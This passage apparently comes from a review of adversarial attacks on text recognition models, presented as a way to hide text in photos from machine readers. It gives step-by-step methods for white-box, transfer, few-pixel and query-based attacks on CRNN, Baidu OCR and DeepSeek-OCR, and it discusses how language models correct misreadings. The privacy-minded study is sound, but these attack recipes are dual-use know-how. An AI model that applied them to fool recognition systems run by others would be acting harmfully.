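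In the main targeted test, the attack had to replace two letters with chosen ones. It succeeded on more than 99% of images for every reader and set, in 14 to 61 steps on average. The more accurate readers, such as TRBA, generally took more steps, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their deeper, more complicated networks.

Xu and colleagues' attack was faster than Yuan and colleagues', probably in part because the test was easier. Xu and colleagues replaced two letters and stopped at the first success, while Yuan and colleagues replaced whole words and kept running the attack to shrink the perturbation after the output had changed. Swapping between BUSINESS and IMPORTED changes all eight letters, which hides a word much better than changing two letters quickly.

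Untargeted attacks were faster still, usually needing fewer than ten steps and often only one or two against Rosetta. But an attack could count as a success while barely changing the output. "You" became "youu", "open" became "openn", "nvidia" became "ividia" and "coffee" became "coffel".

The perturbations were also very faint. A typical L2 distance in the targeted test was 1.25, or about 2.8 levels per pixel on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly over a grey crop of 32 × 100 pixels. For untargeted attacks on Rosetta, the distance was often about 0.25, or roughly half a level per pixel. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the picture could round much of that perturbation away. A protector should therefore run the check in step 6 on the rounded image.

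Untargeted success fell clearly below 99% only for CRNN, at 92.3% on SynthText, 94.9% on ICDAR 2003, 96.1% on ICDAR 2013 and 98.3% on IIIT5K. Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Resistance to small perturbations can't be the reason on SynthText, because the targeted attack made CRNN misread all 4,000 images as the target text under the same cap on pixel changes. Suitable perturbations therefore existed, but the untargeted search failed to find some of them.

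The loss may be responsible. The search lowers the probability of the true word without aiming for any particular wrong letter, so it can weaken several correct letters without any rival overtaking them, whereas a targeted loss raises one specific rival. The difference would matter most where the correct letters start with a large lead. CRNN read more than 90% of the unaltered words correctly on the three sets with the lowest success rates. The search took 12.9 steps on SynthText, compared with 3.0 on ICDAR 2015, where CRNN read only 69% correctly. MJSynth, the other synthetic set, is an exception, since CRNN was also very accurate there but the attack succeeded on 99.1% of images.

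Another possible explanation is how Xu and colleagues counted successes. They do not say whether they excluded words that a recognition model misread before any perturbation. If they counted those words as successes, the rates would be inflated most on the datasets that CRNN read badly.

### Smaller perturbations and faster generation

*Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks against Scene Text Recognition* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, ICPR 2020) presents a loss designed to find the smallest change that causes any error. They attacked ASTER, a text recognition model with an attention decoder. According to *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition*, the attack succeeded on every image in four standard datasets.

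The loss starts from the *margin* of each character, which is the network's score for the correct character minus its score for the strongest rival. A positive margin means that the reader still gets the character right. The attack minimises

S × H × (sum of all positive margins)

S is the probability of the whole true word. H is a smooth function of the smallest margin, close to 1 while every character is correct and close to 0 once any character is wrong. Suppose the margins for the letters of MILL are 5, 4, 3 and 6. When the perturbation pushes the third margin just below zero, H falls towards 0 and so does the whole loss, even though the other three margins are still large. Further changes would then barely lower the loss, so the attack might leave the other letters intact and produce MIIL.

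This reduces the perturbation but is poorly suited to hiding text. Without S and H, the loss is the sum of the positive margins, which reaches zero only when each correct character has a higher-scoring rival. Beerens and Higham used a loss of this kind, with tokens instead of characters, in their untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack on TrOCR. Someone protecting text could use the same sum against a scene text reader, though the perturbation would be somewhat larger.

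Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition Based on Adversarial Networks*, removed the loop for each image. Their method builds on AdvGAN, in which a generator network learns to produce perturbations. During training, gradients from the reader push the generator towards images that the reader misreads, while gradients from a second network, which learns to tell altered images from originals, push it towards images that look natural. After training, the generator perturbs a new image in a single forward pass. Liu and colleagues call the attack "semi-white-box" because it needs the reader's gradients only during training.

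The attack succeeded on 85.3% of images from ICDAR 2003 and 87.0% from ICDAR 2013, with a structural similarity (a measure of how alike two images look) of over 90%. The recognition model still read about one word in seven correctly. A phone app could run the generator on every picture, check the result with the recognition model, and use the slower loop on any words that were still legible. However, the check and the loop would both require the recognition model to be on the phone, which would offset some of the generator's efficiency.

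### Newer readers

All the scene text readers in these experiments date from 2015 to 2019, and accuracy on ordinary photographs has improved considerably since then. Apart from work on multimodal language models, no published white-box study appears to report comparable success rates for scene text readers released between 2024 and 2026, such as SVTRv2 or PP-OCRv5.

The closest evidence comes from Beerens and Higham, who attacked TrOCR in 2023. TrOCR splits the image into patches and processes them with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Unlike CRNN and its successors, it has no convolutional layers. Beerens and Higham used the smallest version, which has 62 million parameters, on 1,861 images of handwritten text.

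In one example, Beerens and Higham scaled the same perturbation to different sizes. When its L2 size was 0.1% of the image's, TrOCR read "Thetans" as "Rhetau" and "are" as "one", but much of the sentence was still recognisable. At 1%, the output no longer resembled the sentence, yet the perturbation remained essentially invisible. This suggests that someone protecting text may be able to strengthen the perturbation well past the first error before people notice it. The evidence is for handwriting, though, and Beerens and Higham cite other research suggesting that vision transformers are generally harder to fool than convolutional networks.

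*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence, which cleans perturbed text images, against several white-box attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The test sets, MNIST and EMNIST, contain single handwritten characters, so the results cannot show how a reader handles a perturbed word, where it must also get the number and order of the letters right.

*STR-Cert* (2024) tries to prove that no perturbation within a given L-infinity limit can change the text a reader model decodes from an image. A failed attack doesn't prove this, since a better attack might succeed. The method gives every pixel a range of allowed values and checks whether the model would output the same text for every image in those ranges. It covers several model designs, including ViTSTR, a transformer for scene text. For someone trying to make the text unreadable to machines, such a proof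 would mean that the limit is too small for that image and model, and that searching further within it won't help.

### The best case for a protector

A protector who has the weights can also do everything that someone without them can, so white-box results indicate the most that a perturbation of a given size could achieve against a given text reader. Against older scene text readers, the maximum success rate is close to 100% if any wrong character counts as a success. It may also be high under a stricter standard, since Yuan and colleagues' attack made CRNN output an unrelated word for practically every image, which would leave a snooper with little more than the number of letters.

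To reach the upper limit of effectiveness, the protector needs the model's weights and must also know which program will read the picture, how it crops and scales the text, and how it decodes the result. This is realistic against a specific open-source program such as Tesseract, if the snooper uses the same version and settings. The protector can't realistically know all this for a photograph on a public page, and most of Xu and colleagues' perturbations failed when a different model read the image.

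## Black-box methods: protecting text from a model one cannot inspect

Black-box methods differ in how much feedback they need from the reader. Transfer, which relies on a substitute model, needs none. Other methods query the reader repeatedly and use either the probabilities it assigns to its output or only the text it returns.

Querying a commercial service gives it the text that the protector is trying to hide from others, because the first versions of the picture are nearly identical to the original. Querying a program that runs on the protector's own computer avoids this problem, even if the program's workings are secret.

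### Transfer between five readers

Xu and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer between the five scene text readers from their white-box experiments. They computed perturbations on one reader, gave the altered images to the other four, and averaged the success rates over seven sets of real photographs. Each row gives the success rates, in per cent, for perturbations from one reader.

| Computed on | CRNN | Rosetta | STAR-Net | RARE | TRBA | Average |
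|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | – | 25.1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.0 | 22.8 |
| Rosetta | 11.9 | – | 9.1 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| STAR-Net | 15.2 | 16.3 | – | 19.4 | 9.8 | 15.1 |
| RARE | 16.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 | – | 9.1 | 12.6 |
| TRBA | 13.6 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 15.8 | – | 13.3 |

The average success rate over all twenty pairs is about 15%, compared with close to 100% for white-box attacks. The white-box attack stops as soon as the output changes, so the altered image is only just past the point where the attacked model misreads it. Another model has different weights and may still read the word correctly.

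TRBA, the most accurate of the five models, was also the least affected by perturbations made for the others, with transfer rates between 6% and 16%. It misreads about 15% of the unaltered words in these sets. The transfer rates evidently exclude those words, since the lowest would probably be higher than 6% otherwise. Perturbations from three of the four other models therefore caused errors less often than TRBA makes them on unaltered words.

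CRNN was the best source of perturbations and Rosetta the worst. (The paper's text names TRBA as the worst, but its figures show Rosetta.) Xu and colleagues conclude that CRNN generates more effective adversarial images despite its simple design, but its perturbations may have transferred better only because the attack had to change the images more to fool it. In the untargeted white-box test on the same seven sets, the mean L2 distance was about 0.75 for CRNN, 0.54 for STAR-Net, 0.46 for TRBA, 0.39 for RARE and 0.28 for Rosetta. The five readers rank in the same order by how well their perturbations transfer. However, Xu and colleagues do not state whether they transferred the untargeted perturbations or the targeted ones, which are closer to each other in size and do not follow this order.

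Even CRNN's average of 23% offers little protection for a label with several details. If CRNN had an independent 23% chance of misreading each of the surname, the address and the tracking number, it would misread all three on only about 1% of labels.

### A commercial scene text reader

Xu and colleagues also sent 800 altered images to Baidu OCR, a commercial service. Targeted perturbations computed on CRNN succeeded on 26.70% of images, and untargeted ones on 22.31%. For perturbations computed on TRBA, the rates were 25.05% and 20.90%. The targeted perturbations probably did slightly better because they were larger.

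The paper describes the misreadings it prints as completely different from the original text, but each keeps nearly the whole word. Baidu read "wrappers" as "wrapper", "logistic" as "ogistIC", "graphic" as "9raphic" and "books" as "OOKS". A snooper could correct all four with a spelling checker.

These rates may also overstate the effect of the perturbations. Xu and colleagues do not report Baidu's error rate on the 800 unaltered images. They also mention that Baidu may use a different character set from their own models, which could produce mismatches on any image. Either problem might explain why Baidu seemed easier to mislead than TRBA, even though TRBA was trained on the same data as the model that supplied the gradients and Baidu presumably was not.

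### Identity cards

In *Research on Black-box Attack Algorithm by Targeting ID Card Text Recognition*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) achieved a success rate of 100% on another Baidu product, which reads Chinese identity cards. They present their method as a way to protect the privacy of people whose cards appear in images. They first trained two CRNN readers as substitutes for the unknown reader. To avoid using real people's data, they generated about 300,000 training images of names, addresses, dates and card numbers in the official typefaces and sizes.

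Their method then alters an image in ten steps. Each step works roughly as follows.

1. Apply a mask that removes any perturbation from the characters themselves, so that only the background changes.
2. Make several variants of the image, including dimmed copies, slightly shifted pixel values, and random changes of scale, brightness and noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the reading loss on each variant and average the results.
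4. Blur the averaged gradient, which makes the perturbation smoother, and add it to the gradients from earlier steps.
5. Move every background pixel by a tenth of the permitted limit, up or down according to the sign of the accumulated gradient.

The last two steps use a technique called momentum:

g ← μ × g + gradient / ‖gradient‖₁

x′ ← clip(x′ + α × sign(g))

Here g is the accumulated gradient, ‖gradient‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit. Xu, Feng and colleagues set μ to 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight. Averaging and accumulation favour changes that weaken the text under many conditions over changes that exploit a peculiarity of the substitute.

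With the published settings, the averaging takes 1,050 gradient computations per image (105 per step), while momentum alone takes 10. It also works better. In tests where one substitute supplied the gradients and the other served as the unknown reader, with pixel changes limited to 32 on the 0–255 scale, momentum alone succeeded on 41% or 59% of images, depending on which reader had which role. The full method succeeded on 75% or 89%.

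For the test on Baidu's card reader, the group altered 100 names and 100 card numbers and placed them back on complete cards.

| Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Names misread | Card numbers misread |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% |
| 64 | 12% | 9% |
| 80 | 45% | 44% |
| 96 | 84% | 80% |
| 128 | 100% | 100% |

A limit of 128 lets a background pixel move by half the full range, from white to mid-grey. Xu and colleagues' scene text attack capped each change at about 25 levels and typically used far less. At a limit of 48, nearly twice that cap, the card attack misled Baidu on 1% or 2% of images, compared with 21% to 27% on scene text. The 100% is therefore mainly due to the strength of the perturbation, and Xu, Feng and colleagues also identify the limit as the main factor.

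The mask made such a strong perturbation tolerable by keeping noise off the characters, which people otherwise struggle to read. It lowered the average success rate by only 1.4 percentage points for names and 1.2 for card numbers. Xu, Feng and colleagues judged legibility from sample images and did not test it on people. A card with a heavily mottled background no longer looks much like the original, but that may be acceptable to someone who only wants friends to be able to read it.

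Every card has the same typeface, text size and background, so the group could also generate realistic training data and separate the characters from the background with a simple brightness threshold. Even so, perturbations with a limit of 48 were almost useless against Baidu, though they misled the group's own second reader on more than 90% of images. The group attributes the difference to Baidu's different model and training data. Both of the group's readers had learned from the same generated images, which made transfer between them unrealistically easy.

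A courier's labels also share a layout, so someone could use the same method by generating thousands of fake labels and training a substitute on them. Parcel photographs would still be harder to protect than the cards, because the label may be tilted, creased or partly in shadow. Xu, Feng and colleagues left rotation out of their variants, reasoning that the software straightens the text before reading it.

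Their success rate counts any difference from the true text as a success, and they give no character error rate for Baidu. Their local tests suggest that much of the text can survive a successful attack. At a limit of 48, the attack succeeded on 93% of images against one of their local readers, but the character error rate was only 45%. At a limit of 80, the error rate was 62% for that reader and 96% for the other. In one Baidu result they print for a limit of 128, the service misread the name and failed to detect the card number.

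The group also tested perturbations made with one of its CRNN readers on two other designs, a reader with an attention decoder and a transformer. At a limit of 8, the attack succeeded on about 70% of images against both, compared with 5% against the other CRNN reader. Xu, Feng and colleagues conclude that the two newer designs easily mistake noise for characters. However, they report no accuracy for these readers on unaltered cards, so the readers could have performed badly from the start. The attention reader's character error rate was already 77% at a limit of 8 and rose only to 81% at 48. Attention decoders showed no consistent weakness on scene text, where both the easiest of the five readers to mislead, RARE, and the hardest, TRBA, use them.

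Strong perturbations also survived printing. The group printed ten cards that had already misled Baidu at a perturbation limit of 128, and photographed them with a phone at three distances and in three kinds of light. Baidu misread the name and card number in all 90 photographs. It read the other fields correctly, so the address was still exposed.

### Searching for a few pixels

If the text-recognition model returns probabilities along with the text, the protector doesn't need a substitute model. A perturbation that lowers the probability of MILL from 0.99 to 0.90 leaves the output unchanged, but the drop shows that the change is useful. A search can keep such changes and add to them until the model misreads the word.

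The few-pixel methods use *differential evolution*, a general search procedure that needs no gradients. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) applied it to image classifiers, changing five pixels by an average of about 19 levels per colour channel.

1. Create a group of random candidates. Each one is a short list of pixels, with a column, a row and a new brightness for each pixel.
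2. Apply each candidate to the image, query the reader and record the probability of MILL.
3. For each candidate, pick three others at random, a, b and c, and combine their numbers as a + F × (b − c), where F is a fixed weight. If a pixel is in column 40 in a, 62 in b and 52 in c, and F is 0.5, the new column is 45.
4. Mix the result with the existing candidate by taking each number from one or the other at random.
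5. Round the numbers, apply the mixture to the image and query the reader again.
6. Keep whichever of the two candidates gives MILL the lower probability.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the output changes or the queries run out.

The step sizes adjust automatically. At first the candidates are scattered, so b − c is large and the search covers the whole crop. Later they cluster around the same promising pixels, and the steps become small.

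The same procedure can search for other kinds of change, such as the accents and similar marks that *When Vision Fails* (2023) inserts into typed text so that OCR misreads it once it becomes an image. This method requires control over the typed text, which someone photographing a printed label does not have.

Each new candidate needs a query, so the total grows quickly. A group of 100 candidates that goes through 50 rounds takes 5,100 queries for one word.

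Xu, Dai and Cao (2021), in *Less Is Better*, adapted the search to scene text. Their attack exploits recurrent layers, which let a pixel beside one letter also affect the reading of letters further away. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* compiles results for four text-recognition models on four sets of images. The attack changed between 4 and 7 pixels per crop and succeeded on 94.7% to 100% of images. It succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against Rosetta, which has no recurrent layers, so those layers can't be essential to the attack.

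*The Best Protection is Attack* reduces the number of queries by limiting the search to discrete values. In a crop of 32 × 100 pixels, a single pixel change has about 819,000 possible combinations of position and brightness. Considering only black and white would reduce that to 6,400.

According to the review, *The Best Protection is Attack* also switches between two versions of differential evolution. The standard version tests a whole generation before replacing any candidate, so the computer can test many at once. The other replaces each candidate as soon as it finds a better one, which needs fewer queries but can get stuck on a mediocre solution. The method replaces candidates one at a time when the current generation already seems close to a solution, and otherwise replaces them a whole generation at once. It abandons the search if it appears stuck.

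In the review's comparison, this version also changed 4 to 7 pixels and succeeded on 97.2% to 100% of images. On the same readers and image sets, the review reports that Xu and colleagues' white-box attack changed about 1,130 to 2,350 pixels and succeeded on 93.5% to 100% of images. Some of these white-box rates are lower than those Xu and colleagues originally published. For untargeted attacks against TRBA on ICDAR 2013, for example, the review reports 93.5% and the original paper 99.9%. The few-pixel search therefore succeeds about as often as the white-box attack, though small differences between their success rates are not meaningful.

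The review lists no query counts, and *The Best Protection is Attack* describes its reduction in queries only as "great". Without a count, it is hard to judge whether the method would be practical on a service that charges per image or limits how many images a user can send.

It is also unclear how many commercial services return enough information. Xu, Feng and colleagues write that the 2023 method needs a probability for every character, which restricts its use on commercial readers. They also write that it succeeded on only about 40% of images against Baidu's scene text reader. That is better than the 21% to 27% from transfer, but Baidu's reader still got most of the words right.

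Even a few changed pixels can be easy to see, because each may change strongly and may correspond to several pixels in the original photograph. If a word is 96 pixels high in the photograph and the recognition model shrinks it to 32, changing one pixel of the shrunken crop requires changing a block of about nine in the photograph, so changing seven requires changing about 63. On a white parcel label, these might look like specks of dirt. People could still read the address and might not suspect that anyone had altered the picture.

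The bigger drawback is that the search stops at the first error. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Irreversible Attack* that earlier attacks on scene text readers garble only a few characters and concentrate the changed pixels in one area. Someone protecting text would have to keep searching after the first error, which would take more queries and probably change more pixels.

Two other black-box methods in the review work on images with only black and white pixels. Scar, by Balkanski and colleagues, saves queries by first testing the pixels that earlier results suggest will have the most effect. Its designers extended it to attack software that reads the amounts on bank cheques. Bayram and Barner's EcoBA flips pixels in pairs, one in the background and one on a character. They tested it on small classifiers with a single dataset, so its success rates are weak evidence of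 how it would work on photographs, where pixels have many brightness levels and the model outputs a whole string.

### When only the text comes back

Without probabilities, the search can only compare output strings. Most small changes to an image leave the string the same, so the protector can't tell which changes help. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024) addresses this problem for image-captioning models. Its method first finds the regions that most affect the output, then uses an evolutionary search to alter only those regions.

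Sun and colleagues tried a different approach on the document reader DeepSeek-OCR. They score each output by its similarity to the transcription of the unaltered page:

similarity = 2M / (length of output + length of original transcription)

M is the total length of the passages that match in both strings. "14 HILL LANE" and "14 MILL LANE" have 12 characters each, counting spaces, and share "14 " and "ILL LANE", so M is 11 and the similarity is 22/24, or about 0.92. Identical strings score 1 and strings with no characters in common score 0. The goal of an untargeted attack is to lower the similarity.

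The similarity has no usable gradient, so Sun and colleagues estimate one. They generate a random pattern that covers the whole image, add it to the current picture and query the model, then subtract the same pattern and query again. If adding the pattern gives the lower similarity, the picture should move towards the pattern, and otherwise away from it. They average over several patterns:

estimated gradient = (1/q) × Σ [L(x′ + h × uᵢ) − L(x′ − h × uᵢ)] / (2h) × uᵢ

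L is the similarity, uᵢ is a random pattern, h sets its strength and q is the number of patterns. An optimiser then adjusts the picture in the direction opposite to the estimated gradient, changing each pixel by no more than the permitted limit, normally 8 of 255 levels.

Sun and colleagues test four patterns per step, which takes eight queries, and use one more to check the new picture. With 20 steps and one initial query for the original transcription, a page takes at most 181 queries. Testing every pixel value separately would be impractical, because an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in three colours has about 3.1 million values and a single step would take 6.3 million queries.

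The number of queries does not depend on the size of the image, but the quality of the gradient estimate does. Four random patterns cover a tiny fraction of the possible directions in an image with 3.1 million values. Even if the similarity changed smoothly, the correlation between the estimated and true gradients would be only about 0.001, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a 32 × 100 pixel greyscale crop of a single word, it would be about 0.035. The search might therefore work better on a short label than on a page, but a short string also provides fewer chances to detect a change.

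Saving images as files causes another difficulty, because rounding and compression can erase a faint pattern. Sun and colleagues save each test picture as a JPEG before the model reads it, as a real service might. If the pattern is erased, both queries return the same text and the pattern contributes nothing to the estimate. A stronger pattern survives but makes the estimate less accurate.

The attack missed the success threshold of 0.05 on all nine pilot pages, and the targeted attacks on Chinese pages did not change the output at all. On the demonstration page that sent the model into a repeating loop, the similarity fell to 0.0571, just above the threshold. That output was so long that the similarity could not have exceeded 0.44 even if the model had also transcribed the entire page correctly. The similarity formula implies that passages totalling about 1,000 characters still matched the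 original, although some may be short coincidental matches. The model can therefore recover a substantial amount of text even when the similarity is low. In a targeted run on another demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but never contained the requested phrase.

The pilot also lacks the comparisons needed to show that the search caused these failures. Sun and colleagues had not yet measured how much the model's output varies across repeated readings of the same unaltered page, or how random noise of the same strength affects it.

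Some of their choices also work against a protector. They want to corrupt documents without crashing the software, so they treat an empty output as the worst possible result, but a protector's search should reward one. Their budget of 181 queries was also modest, and a larger one might do better. Until someone tests these changes on photographs, there is no good evidence that a protector who sees only the output string can hide text with a faint perturbation.

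### Comparing the methods

| Method | Knowledge needed | Cost per image | Visibility | Reported success | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on scene text | The reader's structure and weights | On average, 1 to 13 steps untargeted and 14 to 61 targeted | Very faint, with a mean L2 distance of 0.2 to 1.6 | 92–100% untargeted, over 99% targeted | Cropped words from seven real and two synthetic sets |
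| Transfer of that attack | A substitute model | As above, with no queries | As above | 6–33% between research models, 21–27% on Baidu | Cropped words from the seven real sets, 800 of them for Baidu |
| Transfer on identity cards | A substitute trained on imitation cards | About 1,050 gradient computations, with no queries | Obvious at the highest limit, but only in the background | 1–2% at a limit of 48, 100% at 128 | 100 names and 100 numbers on generated cards |
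| Few-pixel search | Output probabilities | One query per candidate, with no published total | 4 to 7 pixels per crop, possibly altered strongly | 95–100% on research models, about 40% on Baidu | Cropped words from four real sets |
| String-only search | The output text | Up to 181 queries | Faint, with at most 8 of 255 levels per pixel | 0 of 9 pages | Document pages |

The white-box and transfer figures for scene text are the easiest to compare because they come from the same method, readers and image sets. The few-pixel results are also roughly comparable with the white-box ones, since the review lists both for the same four readers and four image sets, and a single wrong character counts as success in both.

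The three Baidu results are not directly comparable. The 100% result comes from a card reader, attacked with a perturbation several times stronger than those used on scene text. The two scene text results, 21% to 27% and about 40%, come from the same kind of service, but Baidu may have updated its model between the 2020 and 2023 studies.

The 0% for the string-only search isn't comparable with the other rates, because Sun and colleagues required almost the entire transcription of a page to change, while the other studies accepted one wrong character in a word or field. Few of the misreadings from the scene text attacks would pass the stricter test. Reading "wrappers" as "wrapper", for instance, still gives a similarity of 0.93.

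## When a misread word can still be recovered

An attack success rate measures how often the machine reader's output is wrong, but someone protecting text needs to know whether a snooper could work out the original text from that output.

Among the successes that Xu and colleagues counted against Baidu OCR, "wrappers" became "wrapper" and "books" became "OOKS". Yuan and colleagues made CRNN read "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS". Each of these adds one success to its study's total, but they hide very different amounts. A spelling checker would accept "wrapper", so the snooper might never notice the error, but has lost only the plural. BUSINESS reveals little except the number of letters. (The Baidu results came from transfer and the CRNN result from a white-box attack, so the contrast says little about which method is better.)

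The character error rate can separate such cases, but it depends on details that studies don't always report. If upper and lower case count as different, turning "books" into "OOKS" takes five edits, and the error rate is 100%, the same as for BUSINESS. If case is ignored, the rate is 20%. A word can still be recoverable even when the error rate is 100% with case ignored. A reader that outputs "800X5" for BOOKS gets every character wrong, but anyone who tries similar-looking characters will soon find the word.

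### Counting the remaining candidates

A better way to judge a misreading is to count the texts that could have produced it. If a snooper has n equally likely candidates, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ n bits, and each bit learned halves the list. For a word from a list of 50,000, the uncertainty starts at about 15.6 bits. A snooper who sees OOKS and suspects a missing first letter might consider books, cooks, hooks, looks and rooks. Those five candidates leave 2.3 bits, so the snooper has learned more than 13 of the original 15.6.

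Words are rarely equally likely, which usually helps the snooper. If the sign hangs above a shop window and the snooper gives "books" a probability of 80% and the other four candidates 5% each, only about 1.1 bits of uncertainty remain. For BUSINESS, a snooper who knows only the length still faces 12.8 bits if 7,000 words on the list have eight letters.

Licence plates have no dictionary, but counting works for them too. There are about 78 billion strings of seven letters and digits, or 36.2 bits. If the reader substitutes one character and its position is unknown, the true plate is one of 7 × 35 = 245 candidates. The table extends this to more errors, on the assumption that the snooper knows how many characters are wrong. The last column adds the assumption that 40 million plates are in use, spread evenly over all possible strings.

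| Wrong characters | Candidates | Bits left | Other candidates in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25,725 | 14.7 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 20.5 | 770 |
| 7 | 64 billion | 35.9 | 33 million |

If only one character is wrong, a snooper with access to a vehicle register will usually find just one registered plate that fits. But real plates follow a format, which makes it more likely that several will fit. If every plate has five letters and two digits in fixed places, 143 possible plates differ from the misread one by a single character, and those in use are the correct plate and about five others. The make and colour of the car in the photograph would often identify the correct one.

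Other numbers have built-in redundancy. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which lets software detect typing errors. If one digit of a 16-digit number is misread, there are 144 possible corrections, but only one replacement at each position satisfies the check, so the snooper needs to consider 16.

### Corrupting every character

When several characters in a word are misread, many more words could be the original. *Towards Irreversible Attack*, by Li and colleagues, presents multi-population coevolution search, which attacks each character in the image. The method is meant to leave errors that a dictionary or language model can't easily correct.

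Earlier searches concentrate their altered pixels around a few characters, probably because they score each candidate on the whole word. Suppose a reader gives each letter of MILL a probability of 0.99, and the search scores candidates by the product of the four, with lower being better. One candidate reduces only one letter, to 0.5, for a product of 0.49. Another reduces all four to 0.9, for a product of 0.66. The search selects the first, although it leaves three letters at 0.99. Altering more pixels near the damaged letter may then be the quickest way to lower the product further.

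Li and colleagues split the overall objective into sub-objectives so that the search has to attack each character. In the example, one group of candidates would target the M and another the I, and ruining the M would not count toward the second group's sub-objective.

Changes that work separately may fail when the search combines them, a problem called joint perturbation shift. Suppose three altered pixels make the reader misread the M in an otherwise intact word. Changing the other letters also alters the features around the M, so the same three pixels may no longer be enough. In an attention decoder, errors in earlier letters can also interfere.

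Li and colleagues address this with a "coevolution energy function". In a coevolutionary search, the program tests a candidate from one group together with good candidates from the others, so a change scores well only if it works in combination with them. A simple score of this kind would apply all the changes at once and add up the probabilities the reader still gives to the correct characters. Further damage to a character the reader already gets wrong would not earn a better score, which would keep the groups from returning to the same letter.

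They report that the method outperformed earlier attacks on recent scene text readers. Corrupting every character is the right goal for someone protecting text, but it is likely to take many queries. If each letter of an eight-letter word had its own group of 100 candidates, and every candidate needed a separate query, 50 rounds would take about 40,800 queries, eight times as many as with a single group. "Irreversible" may also be too strong, because an output like 800X5 would corrupt every character of BOOKS and a reader could still guess the word.

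### Does a partial error defeat a search?

A defender of the usual success rate could reply that most snooping is automated and nobody will try to work out the misread words. A company that indexes millions of photographs stores whatever the reader outputs. If a single wrong letter makes it store MILL LAME, a search for "Mill Lane" won't return the parcel photograph.

A search can tolerate misread characters if it accepts near matches as well as exact ones. Suppose a snooper is looking for one license plate in a collection that contains ten million others, and accepts any output with at most one wrong character. If plates were random strings of seven letters and digits, the search would return about 0.03 false matches on average. With a fixed format of five letters and two digits, it would return about one. A perturbation that changes one character therefore offers almost no protection against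 this snooper. Short common words are easier to protect, because a misreading such as LAME could have come from GAME, NAME, LIME or many other words.

Long texts are even harder to hide from a search. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) searched 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers with 384 questions, using both the raw output of Apple's OCR software and a version that a language model had corrected. The OCR software misread about 12% of words in a sample of 94 snippets from the same archive. Yet keyword search ranked the results about equally well on both versions, scoring 66.0 on the raw text and 65.5 on the corrected text, where 100 is a perfect ranking. Adding a search by meaning and a model that reorders the results raised the scores to 84.9 on the raw text and 87.1 on the corrected text.

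Natural errors at that rate did little to hide a newspaper article from search, presumably because the other words still matched the question. The text of a letter in a photograph would have some of the same redundancy, but a name badge has almost none, so the argument about exact search is strongest for badges.

### Correction by dictionary or language model

Dictionary-based correction handles each word separately by looking for entries a few edits away. A language model can also use the surrounding text, so it might flag even a correctly spelled word as a misreading, such as BUSINESS in BUSINESS WINES AND CHEESES.

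Konstantinidis and colleagues measured how well this works on natural OCR errors. They transcribed the 94 snippets by hand, ran five OCR programs on them and gave the outputs to ten language models. EasyOCR, an open-source program, misread 53.2% of words but only 10.9% of characters. Many of the misread words therefore probably had only one or two wrong letters, much like the typical output of an attack that stops early. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without seeing the page, reduced the word error rate to 12.6% and the character error rate to 3.4%.

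The cost of correction is unlikely to deter a bulk collector. For the search experiment, Konstantinidis and colleagues corrected the archive's text with Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose partly for its price and speed. In the test on the 94 snippets, Gemini 3 Flash reduced word errors by 58% on average across the five programs, almost as much as the best model's 61%.

Weaker models can introduce new errors. Qwen3 32B increased character errors by 2.4% on average, although it reduced word errors by 36%. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute the increase to the model adding text instead of repairing what was there. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (Bhandari and Harit, 2026) also found that model size had a strong effect. Without special training, a model with 3 billion parameters removed 9.2% of the word errors in Hindi news sentences,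 and one with 27 billion removed 55.0%. In Marathi, which uses the same script, the figures were 0.4% and about 33%, so a snooper's success may depend on the language of the sign.

A corrector can also change words that were already right. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, studied this problem in historical newspapers and books. The method has a language model rewrite a whole passage, splits the changes into small edits, and uses a second, much smaller model to accept or reject each one. The smaller model improved the results of all five language models in the main test, including two that played no part in its training. Filters of this kind make a corrector less likely to replace an unusual surname with a common one, a mistake that would help someone trying to hide the name.

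Fonseca Cacho's experiments also suggest why short texts are harder to correct. When a model with 8 billion parameters received the exact location of every error and had to write a replacement for each, it raised the error rate from 2.8% to 5.6%. It did better when it rewrote the whole passage and the program then discarded every edit that didn't touch a real error. The error locations alone were not enough for this model, and a three-word label offers much less context than a newspaper passage.

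A more serious objection is that these measurements all concern natural errors. OCR programs tend to confuse similar shapes, and a corrector can learn these patterns, but a perturbation may turn an M into any character the search reaches. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) gives this objection some support. A small corrector trained on 6,000 pairs of EasyOCR output and clean text had no effect or did harm on the output of other readers, whose errors followed different patterns.

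The objection weakens if the snooper can obtain the protector's software. The snooper could then perturb thousands of images with known text, run the reader on them and train a corrector on the resulting errors. Training may not be necessary. Bhandari and Harit showed a language model examples with misreadings similar to the one it had to fix, which lowered the Hindi word error rate by 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points compared with random examples from the same news domain. A perturbation that produces the same kind of error every time is especially vulnerable to this kind of correction.

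In the best available test on deliberately protected text, Salaun and colleagues protected nine university assignments with visible stripes, wider spacing and uneven opacity. They then gave the OCR output to ChatGPT and graded its answers.

| OCR program | Word errors, unprotected | Word errors, protected | ChatGPT's score, unprotected | ChatGPT's score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 24.9% | 96.7% | 94.4% | 77.8% |
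| GOT-OCR2 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
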